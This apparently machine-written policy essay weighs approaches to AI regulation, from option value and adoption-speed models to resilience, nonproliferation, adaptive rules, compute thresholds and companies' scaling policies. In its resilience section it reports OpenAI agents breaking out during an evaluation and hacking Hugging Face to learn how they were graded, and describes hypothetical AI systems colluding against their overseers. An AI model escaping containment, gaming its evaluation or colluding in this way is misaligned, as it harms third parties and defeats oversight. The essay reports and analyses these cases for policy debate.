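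Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, like letting the trout die out, because other people can keep copies of the weights. If a government delays the release and the model turns out to be harmless, it can still allow it next year. Delay protects much less option value when a model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it later.

Regulation can also be hard to undo. Governments seldom repeal statutes, and repealing a needless rule does not bring back a startup that failed because of it. The OECD notes a similar conflict in climate policy, where a government cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, and cannot reverse the warming if it spends too little. So a government can't use option value to decide whether to regulate AI until someone has worked out which mistake would be harder to correct.

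### How fast should a society adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If this happens, some sectors that have switched cannot return to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage, because people are misusing better tools.

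Society learns about the danger by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the estimated chance of a future one, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology when a disaster strikes cannot stop using it, and that damage in each sector is one to five times its output.

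They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the sectors where it could do the least harm, and speed up as the danger decreases. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

Faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. It makes a disaster worse, and it means that most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of it. This result holds only when the potential damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more quickly.

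Acemoglu and Lensman expect private companies to adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the harm. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector, but setting those taxes would require detailed knowledge of the damage. A cruder alternative is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Rinehart, Acemoglu and Lensman all start from uncertainty and the chance to learn, but Rinehart would delay committing to rules, while Acemoglu and Lensman would delay committing to the technology.

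The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the true values of the quantities behind these figures, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Their model also describes how industries adopt a technology, so it has little bearing on a terrorist, who needs access to only one AI model.

The most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years and has a 30% chance of also doing harm of 4 a year. Using it for one year loses 0.2 on average. But if a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, society can keep it only if it is not.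 The second year is then worth 0.7 on average, so adoption gains 0.5 over the two years. If society cannot drop it, the second year also loses 0.2, and full adoption is a mistake. Gans finds that limited early use can sometimes be worthwhile even then, because of what people learn from it.

Both assumptions are true of some AI risks. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, and nobody would want to find out from general use. The effect of chatbots on how well children learn to write will probably become clear only in schools, and Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools could not give the chatbots up. Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if someone can get it without the harm happening first.

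### A worked example

An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. A government thinks there is a *p* = 0.1 chance that a new kind of AI model is dangerous. A rule costs *c* = 8, in any convenient unit. If the model is dangerous and nothing stops it, the harm is *H* = 200. If the government waits and then reacts in time, the harm before it acts is *L* = 20, and the rule still costs *c*.

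The choice turns on two other probabilities. The chance that evidence arrives early enough to act on is *q*, and the chance that a rule written now will fit the real risk is *e*. A rule written after the evidence arrives always fits, and an early rule that does not fit prevents nothing. The expected costs are:

- Waiting: *p*[*q*(*c* + *L*) + (1 − *q*)*H*]
- Acting now: *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*

| Assumption | *q* | *e* | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
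|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence always arrives in time, and the early rule fits | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Evidence arrives in time half the time, and the early rule fits | 0.5 | 1 | 11.4 | 8 |
| Evidence arrives in time half the time, and the early rule fits half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 18 |

If the evidence always comes in time, waiting is better, because there is a 90% chance that the government will never need the rule. If the evidence is often late, acting now is better, but only if the government can write a good rule. When the chance that evidence comes in time (*q*) is 0.5, acting now is better only if the early rule has at least an 83% chance of fitting the risk. When *q* is above about 0.7, waiting is better even if the early rule is certain to fit.

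When capabilities are unpredictable, regulators are less likely to notice a danger in time, which lowers *q*, and less likely to write a rule that addresses it, which lowers *e*. Unpredictability by itself is therefore not a reason to regulate early or to wait. Rapid change mainly lowers *q*, because a danger can arrive before the government reacts, and this favours acting now. It may also lower *e* somewhat, if a rule written for this year's models fits next year's badly.

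The government can also try to raise *q* directly. Suppose a disclosure rule costs 2 and prevents no harm itself, but raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 by making developers report test results and incidents. Waiting with disclosure would cost about 6.5 in total, less than any other option in the second and third rows of the table. An increase that large is optimistic, but in the third row the rule would offset its own cost if *q* rose only to about 0.62. Disclosure is also the easiest measure for the two sides to agree on. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this type, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

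These results depend heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. With *q* at 0.5, waiting beats even a perfect early rule if *p* is below about 0.07. Much of the disagreement between advocates of waiting and advocates of control is probably about *p*.

The example also assumes that a government gets only one attempt at an early rule, but a government whose first rule fails can keep looking for evidence and write another. If it is as likely to get that evidence in time as a government that waited, the loss from acting now in the third row falls from 18 to 13.7. Waiting still has a smaller loss, 11.4. But if the full harm is 2,000 instead of 200, the loss is 101.4 from waiting and 58.7 from acting now. When the possible harm is catastrophic, an early rule can therefore be worth having even if it is unlikely to fit, provided that it does not make a better one harder to adopt.

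Bad rules often do make better ones harder to pass. Companies that have paid to comply may defend a rule that keeps out competitors, and legislators may think they have dealt with the problem. The example leaves out this effect and the yearly cost of a useless rule that nobody repeals. It also leaves out the opposite danger, which Collingridge described, that an industry left alone for long enough becomes too powerful to regulate by the time the evidence arrives.

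The calculation also leaves out forgone benefits, unless *c* includes them. A reporting requirement might cost developers little more than staff time, but a rule that delayed a model capable of finding new medicines could cost far more than 8. If *c* were above 20, acting now would cost more than the whole expected harm.

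## The case for treating AI as a normal technology and building resilience

In the worked example, the choice between acting and waiting depended on *p*, the chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can put a meaningful number on a chance like that. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they look for policies that would be worth having whatever *p* is. Most of these policies build resilience by preparing hospitals, software companies and governments to withstand harm from AI, and they leave developers largely free to build and release models.

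The two use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI with the kinds of measures that worked for earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

### Choosing policies without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model. An insurer can price car insurance from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck, but these forecasters' estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policy are also uncertain. Restricting access to AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make one more likely by weakening defenders.

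They also argue, on political grounds, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model limits freedom in this way, while funding better defences does not. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 posed such a risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative, because further observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic *misalignment*, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions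 of its developer or user, a speculative risk.

The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters of nuclear war have much the same trouble. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. The two kinds of risk do seem to differ only in degree. A government that waits is acting as if *p* were low, even if it declines to name a number.

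Resilience makes the decision less sensitive to *p*. Suppose a programme of defences costs 2 and halves the harm from a dangerous model, whether or not the government reacts in time. If *p* is 0.1 and evidence arrives in time in half of cases, the programme lowers the expected cost of waiting from 11.4 to 7.9, including its own cost. It is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.04. If the same defences also prevent 2 units of harm from ordinary hackers, they cover their cost even if *p* is zero. This is probably the best argument for what Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies, though it applies only to defences that have other uses.

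### Unpredictability as a reason for resilience

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can be a "normal" technology and still be unpredictable. They note that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they connect with chatbots' flattery, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. They think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, predicted the AI of the following years very accurately but got the social effects mostly wrong.

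Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will surprise people, but deny that this is a reason to control models. They argue that if nobody can foresee how people will use a model, tests before release will miss a lot of problems, so governments should put more effort into responding to them well. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the disease.

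Misuse is hard to judge in a laboratory because the harm depends on context. A criminal might use AI to collect details that a company's employees have posted online, choose targets, and write each one a persuasive email. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and only the criminal's own program connects them. A developer that trained its model to refuse them would also hinder ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, where an attack does its damage. Email filters can catch the messages, browsers can block malicious websites, and operating systems can limit what an intruder reaches. Against biological weapons, they would rely on controlling dangerous materials and equipment.

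This argument works well for email but less well for rare, extreme capabilities. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen more contagious, so testers can recognise that capability as dangerous without knowing who will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on Marchant and Stevens, who judged risk analysis and precaution poorly suited to AI. Marchant and Stevens were more cautious about replacing those methods. According to the ASU College of Law's summary of their article, resilience should reduce reliance on them but cannot replace them entirely.

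### What resilience would include

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

- Broad social measures protect the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy, which face many shocks besides AI.
- Investments in knowledge and institutions pay for research on AI risks, bring technical experts into government, improve public understanding of AI, and require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent.
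- Direct defences include early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Decentralising measures encourage competition among developers, including through open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect all their proposals except decentralisation to be useful however AI develops. The AI Futures Project, which expects a far more dangerous future, calls the pair "maybe 75% allies" and also supports transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

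Decentralisation is riskier. If AI systems never become much more capable than people who work with AI, spreading them widely keeps any one company from becoming too powerful. But if a superintelligent system is possible, it would be harder to control in a world with many capable developers and freely downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this risk, and recommend that governments decentralise cautiously and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

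Governments can reverse some of these measures. A legislature can merge regulators it once split, and can tighten or relax competition law. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and suggests rules like those that once stopped American railroads from favouring some customers over others. Such rules would spread power without requiring open model releases, which need the most care of any part of the programme because nobody can undo them.

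Some legal tools for resilience have the same limitation. IRGC's *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) distinguishes procedures that catch problems early from preparations that reduce harm once it occurs. Marchant and Stevens list preparations that include stockpiles of supplies, money set aside to pay for damage, and kill switches. A kill switch would not work on copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

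### The case against nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation* means limiting how many actors can obtain a powerful capability. Governments can try this with export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that such limits would fail because the methods for building capable models are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. Governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to get the same effect.

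They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread quickly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Dependence on a few permitted AI models could create the same weakness. A society that relied on keeping models scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked the weights.

The AI Futures Project doubts that wider access makes a society more adaptable. It points out that a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Having few actors does help a government impose a new rule quickly, but it also makes the damage worse when one of them fails, as bank regulators know.

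In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered Derek Thompson's call for "extraordinary" regulation of AI in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of expected harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
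- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention with only one or two of these marks can still be extraordinary, and each additional mark calls for a stronger justification. Anthropic's proposed rules would not bypass normal lawmaking if Congress passed them, but they would still be based on expected harm and would burden developers for what others might do with their models.

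Developers are directly responsible, however, when their own systems do the damage. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

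The May essay's practical objection is that nonproliferation would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only months. Governments have enforced nuclear nonproliferation, at enormous cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. They consider export controls on chips modest and defensible, but think these do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. To do more, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid online access to capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly ask supporters of such controls where they would stop. Anthropic's framework gives a partial answer, since it covers only very large developers and four named dangers.

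Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months can still be valuable. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment, and attackers get a new hacking capability six months after it starts. The hospital is then exposed for six months, and a three-month delay would halve that time. If the hospital never starts, the delay only postpones the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this reasoning. They think voluntary tests before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare, and they rate such tests low on their scale of extraordinary interventions. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by US experts, similarly concludes that limits on access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but will probably not last, so long-term security depends more on resilience.

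### The precedent of automated bug-finding

Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific historical evidence comes from tools that find flaws in software. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it crash. A *symbolic execution engine* treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down each possible path. The May essay describes these tools as having been "superhuman" for years, because they find flaws on a scale no unaided person could match.

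Anyone, including criminals, could download the automated bug-finding tools that came before language models, and governments did not restrict them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders had the same software as attackers, better access to the systems they were testing, and most of the funding. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the further improvement from language models requires extraordinary measures, since society has already coped with one leap beyond human ability in bug-finding.

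They do not claim that earlier transitions were painless. For a time, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The National Academies also compare the present to the early internet, when security lagged, but judge the stakes higher now because the United States depends far more on computers.

Another weakness of the precedent is that AI increasingly does work that fuzzers leave to skilled people. When a fuzzer makes a program crash, someone usually still has to work out whether the flaw is exploitable and then write the attack. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it can greatly speed up the search for flaws, the writing of attacks and the deception of employees, while defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything. According to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future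 of Cybersecurity* (2025), defenders can no longer assume that they will have time to patch a flaw after it becomes known.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to go through the slow organisational adoption that delays AI's economic effects. But defenders such as hospitals do, because they have to find the money, train staff and test the new software on equipment that keeps patients alive. Slow adoption makes Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook on jobs reassuring, but it weakens a strategy that depends on defenders adopting AI. They propose that governments help the organisations that are furthest behind by funding AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, and by paying people who report flaws in those systems.

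By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried. They wrote that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They now think AI may plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence, and that the evidence justifies urgent action. This brings them closer to people who want oversight to begin before release, though the remedies differ. Kapoor and Narayanan would invest mainly in *control*, which limits what an AI system can do even if it is misaligned, and in standards for how AI companies run themselves. They say known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

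In the longer run, the balance may shift back toward defenders. The National Academies think AI could let organisations continuously find and repair flaws in their own systems, an advantage outsiders would struggle to match.

### Harms that nobody has foreseen

Resilience is supposed to help even with harms nobody predicted, but the most concrete defences Narayanan and Kapoor propose deal with familiar ones. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, will stop some biological attacks but no other kind of harm. Their September essay recommends identifying specific risks and defending against each, which, much like Anthropic's list of four dangers, leaves out harms nobody has identified. Early warning and incident reporting apply to more kinds of harm, but they only work if an unfamiliar harm starts small enough that people have time to notice it and respond.

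Kapoor and Narayanan expect that milder incidents will usually come before serious harm. They point out that OpenAI's agents drew worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet and led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. Both cases come from computer security, where small failures are common and engineers can usually restore what was lost. If someone uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen, there may be no milder incident first.

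Downstream defences could also fail if defenders rely on AI systems that are themselves misaligned. The AI Futures Project imagines American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other but instead make a deal. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer with safeguards that don't depend on a system's intentions, such as giving it access only to what its task requires and shutting it down automatically when it exceeds set limits. These should work against systems of roughly human ability. The two sides disagree mainly about whether they would hold against a much more capable system, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim certainty. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI systems.

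### Why governments neglect resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience, and their 2025 essay gives pandemic prevention as an example. Their reply to Thompson tries to explain the neglect. To build resilience, legislators have to find the money, agencies have to cooperate, and warnings have to reach thousands of organisations that run their own computers. American policymaking gives many people a chance to block each step. By contrast, a president can restrict AI companies with one order, and the burden falls on firms that the public already blames. Even the measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action by May 2026. That November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience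 the most neglected defence against AI risks.

This weakens the comparison with nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor judge nonproliferation by how governments would enforce it in practice, with leaks and evasion, so they should also judge resilience by what governments are likely to fund. A country that rejected controls on models in favor of resilience, and then didn't fund it, would have neither form of protection.

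Who pays for resilience is part of the difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But without another source of money, patients or taxpayers will pay for the hospital's new equipment, while developers keep the profits from the models that made the old equipment unsafe. A levy on large developers could cover some of the cost without restricting what they release.

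## The case for rules that are built to be revised

In the worked example of a possibly dangerous AI model, acting early had a smaller downside when the government could replace a first rule that did not fit the risk. Advocates of revisable rules want governments to make such replacements routinely. They think the pacing problem comes mostly from how legislatures write rules, and that AI has only made this fault more obvious.

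### Where law falls behind

People often describe law and technology as runners in a race that law always loses. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that this treats each of them as a single thing with a measurable position. Many inventions need no new law at all, and the electric can opener is one of them. Trouble starts when a technology lets people do things they could not do before, and it can take four forms:

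- The new activity may need rules of its own, as railways did when they endangered workers and nearby towns.
- Nobody may be sure how existing law applies. Lawyers once argued over whether courts should admit computer printouts as evidence.
- An existing rule may cover conduct it should leave alone, or miss conduct it should cover.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Different institutions have to close these gaps. A tribunal could decide who was responsible for Air Canada's chatbot without a new statute. An agency can correct a threshold that misses dangerous models, if the law lets it. Only a legislature can create a new duty, such as mandatory testing of whether models can help people make biological weapons, so delay in Congress does the most damage when a new duty is needed.

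Lawyers often recommend "technology-neutral" drafting, which describes the conduct a law covers without naming particular machines. Bennett Moses thinks such drafting can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot ensure that a law will still work well for later ones, at least not without making some laws less effective. She suggests asking instead whether agencies, courts and law reform bodies can together keep the law working as technology changes.

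Ramzanali and Lenhart adapted the term "regulatory debt" from programmers, who talk of "technical debt" when hasty code works today but makes later changes harder. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government acted quickly enough, but it left no public standard for the next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that narrow laws for frontier developers may be necessary now. They also want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection, so that officials don't have to improvise each time.

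### How planned adaptation works

Setting up an agency does not ensure that it will revise its rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, reserve the term *planned adaptation* for programmes that commit in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and also make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. In practice, this means four steps:

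1. A regulator sets a provisional rule and states the assumptions behind it.
2. It names the evidence that would test those assumptions, and someone pays to collect it.
3. Experts review the evidence on a fixed date, or after a specified event.
4. The regulator keeps, tightens or relaxes the rule.

Suppose a rule requires biological-weapons tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The regulator could also pay to test a sample of models just below that threshold. The threshold is too high if some of those models help novices make pathogens, and it may be too low if models trained with ten times as many operations do not.

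McCray and colleagues looked for this practice in 32 US regulatory initiatives. They set aside more than half because they could not confirm that the promised reviews had happened, or because the changes were minor. In other cases, agencies changed rules without studying how the old ones had worked, or studied them and changed nothing. Only five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition. The first three are among the most important things the US government regulates. The air pollution reviews led to some looser standards and some stricter ones.

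In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide what to do about it. A scheduled review also gives researchers and their funders a reason to study the rule, whereas few people will pay for research on a question the government treats as closed. This incentive could matter a lot for AI, where developers hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it.

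Agencies rarely choose planned adaptation on their own. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. Agencies may also fear looking indecisive, or struggle to enforce a rule that might soon disappear. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They attribute this partly to assigning reviews to institutions that do not suit the reviews' goals, which can include improving a particular rule or learning how to regulate better in general.

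The usual timetable is also too slow for AI. The Environmental Protection Agency has often missed even its five-year deadline for reviewing air pollution standards. If the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public bodies that use AI. An agency that struggles to review a rule every five years will probably not manage it every three months, unless each review is much smaller.

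### Who fills in the details

Putting a broad duty in the statute and letting someone else write the details can make small revisions easier. *MARLA* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act does this in several layers. A company can revise its own testing procedures, a national authority can issue guidance, and European bodies can change codes of practice or adopt further legal acts, with amending the Act itself as the last resort.

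*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) observes that prominent AI frameworks have ways to adapt but do not specify what information should prompt a change. It defends this openness by arguing that nobody can anticipate every contingency. That is a fair point about unpredictable capabilities, but a regulator that never has to say what would change its mind can ignore inconvenient evidence. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes a compromise in which regulators issuing a rule would record which of its claims they can reasonably estimate, which they can learn only by observation, and which are value judgements. The record would not dictate the next decision, but critics could use it to see which claims to examine.

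Kornbluh worries more about agencies that never act, and wants Congress to give a new AI agency specific duties and firm deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. A strict default would give companies that might otherwise benefit from delay a reason to want the agency to finish its work. Kornbluh also cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that gives technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. These proposals would produce the first standards sooner, but they deal less with revising those standards, and a badly designed default could last a long time if the agency stayed idle.

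A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The deadline makes legislators reconsider the law but doesn't give them new evidence, and a divided legislature may let a good law lapse. Sunset clauses therefore suit reporting requirements better than they suit the only law that keeps a dangerous model off the market.

Soft law avoids the legislature. Gary Marchant's article for the Carnegie Council gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards. Scientists comply because they need to publish. Courts can later treat such standards as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore them. Marchant concedes that soft law is harder to apply to AI, because companies follow guidelines more readily when they benefit, and some AI guidelines would require them to give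 up profits.

Governments can also license private regulators. In a *regulatory market*, the government sets the results that these regulators must achieve and requires each company to hire one. Private regulators can pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models. But they compete for customers, and a company may prefer the least demanding regulator. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee such organisations.

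Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law and because a government agency approves its work. An AI body without that support would have no public law to enforce.

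### Choosing a trigger

Legislators can also build some adaptation into a rule by including *triggers*, which are measurable conditions that bring a duty into force. The duty can then apply to a new model without a new law. A trigger could be based on the computing power used in training, a test result, or an incident, and each type becomes outdated in a different way.

Computing power, or *compute*, is a useful basis for rules because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

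As algorithms improve, a compute threshold fixed in law corresponds to a higher level of capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose 10²⁵ operations is the right threshold today. After three years, developers could reach the same capability with about 4 × 10²³ operations at the slower rate, or fewer than 5 × 10¹⁹ at the faster one.

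A statute could lower the threshold automatically every year, but legislators would have to guess the rate. If they divided it by 3 each year when they should have divided it by 60, the threshold would be 20 times too high after one year and 400 times too high after two. If they lowered it too fast, the law would soon cover many harmless models.

Computation at the time of use, known as *inference*, creates another gap. Suppose a small model solves a programming problem in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in 10 attempts about 40% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. A user who can check the answers automatically can keep one that works, so the model becomes far more useful without further training.

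Longer reasoning can have a similar effect, because the model can work through intermediate steps and correct its mistakes. In an illustration from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer or samples many answers. The second model would fall below both the European threshold and the old American one. A developer can also improve an existing model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on selected examples, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

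*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of performance. The recommendation makes sense, but a regulator cannot fully follow it before release because users decide later how long to run a model and how many answers to request. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look.

Tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute thresholds do, and they can catch a small, efficient model that a threshold misses. But tests become outdated. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, and its questions may have leaked into the training data. Regulators therefore have to replace tests, and retest older models as new tools appear.

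It probably helps if the statute names the danger and lets experts choose the test. But the experts have few established practices to rely on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and cover narrower systems.

Incidents can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. But something has to go wrong first, although a near miss may be enough. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. If three times as many people use a model, reports may triple even though the model is no more dangerous. Companies may also learn to describe events in ways that keep them out of the count. Xavier points out that media coverage of AI incidents varies a lot by subject, so it can serve as an early warning but not as a full measure of harm.

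| Trigger | When regulators can measure it | Why it becomes outdated | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Better algorithms and longer reasoning let models below the line match those above it | Change the threshold and test some models below it |
| Test results | After training | Models outgrow the tests, and new tools bring out further abilities | Replace the tests and repeat them on older models |
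| Incidents | After harm or a near miss | Use grows and reporting habits change | Compare incidents with use and update the definitions |

The triggers work better together. Compute can determine which models to test first, and test results can determine which safeguards a developer must add. A serious incident can reopen both decisions before the next scheduled review.

### What happened to the companies' own triggers

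AI companies have already tried rules with triggers in their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined capability levels and the protections each would require. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. GovAI says such policies have since served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

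Anthropic has revised its policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic planned for revision from the start because it believes that governance in a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

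Relaxing a rule is sometimes right, and the air pollution programme was designed to allow it. This case is worrying because the reason was competition from other developers, which does not make a model any safer and so is not evidence that the old commitment was too strict. Competition might make one company unwilling to keep such a commitment alone, which is an argument for a law that binds its competitors too. Anthropic also wrote the rule, judged the evidence and decided on the change, whereas planned adaptation would divide those jobs.

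Outside evaluators have begun to take over some of the judging. In early 2026 the evaluation group METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could automate AI research. METR (2026) then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version, and published both reviews with an account of the differences.

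These arrangements became closer in the autumn. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

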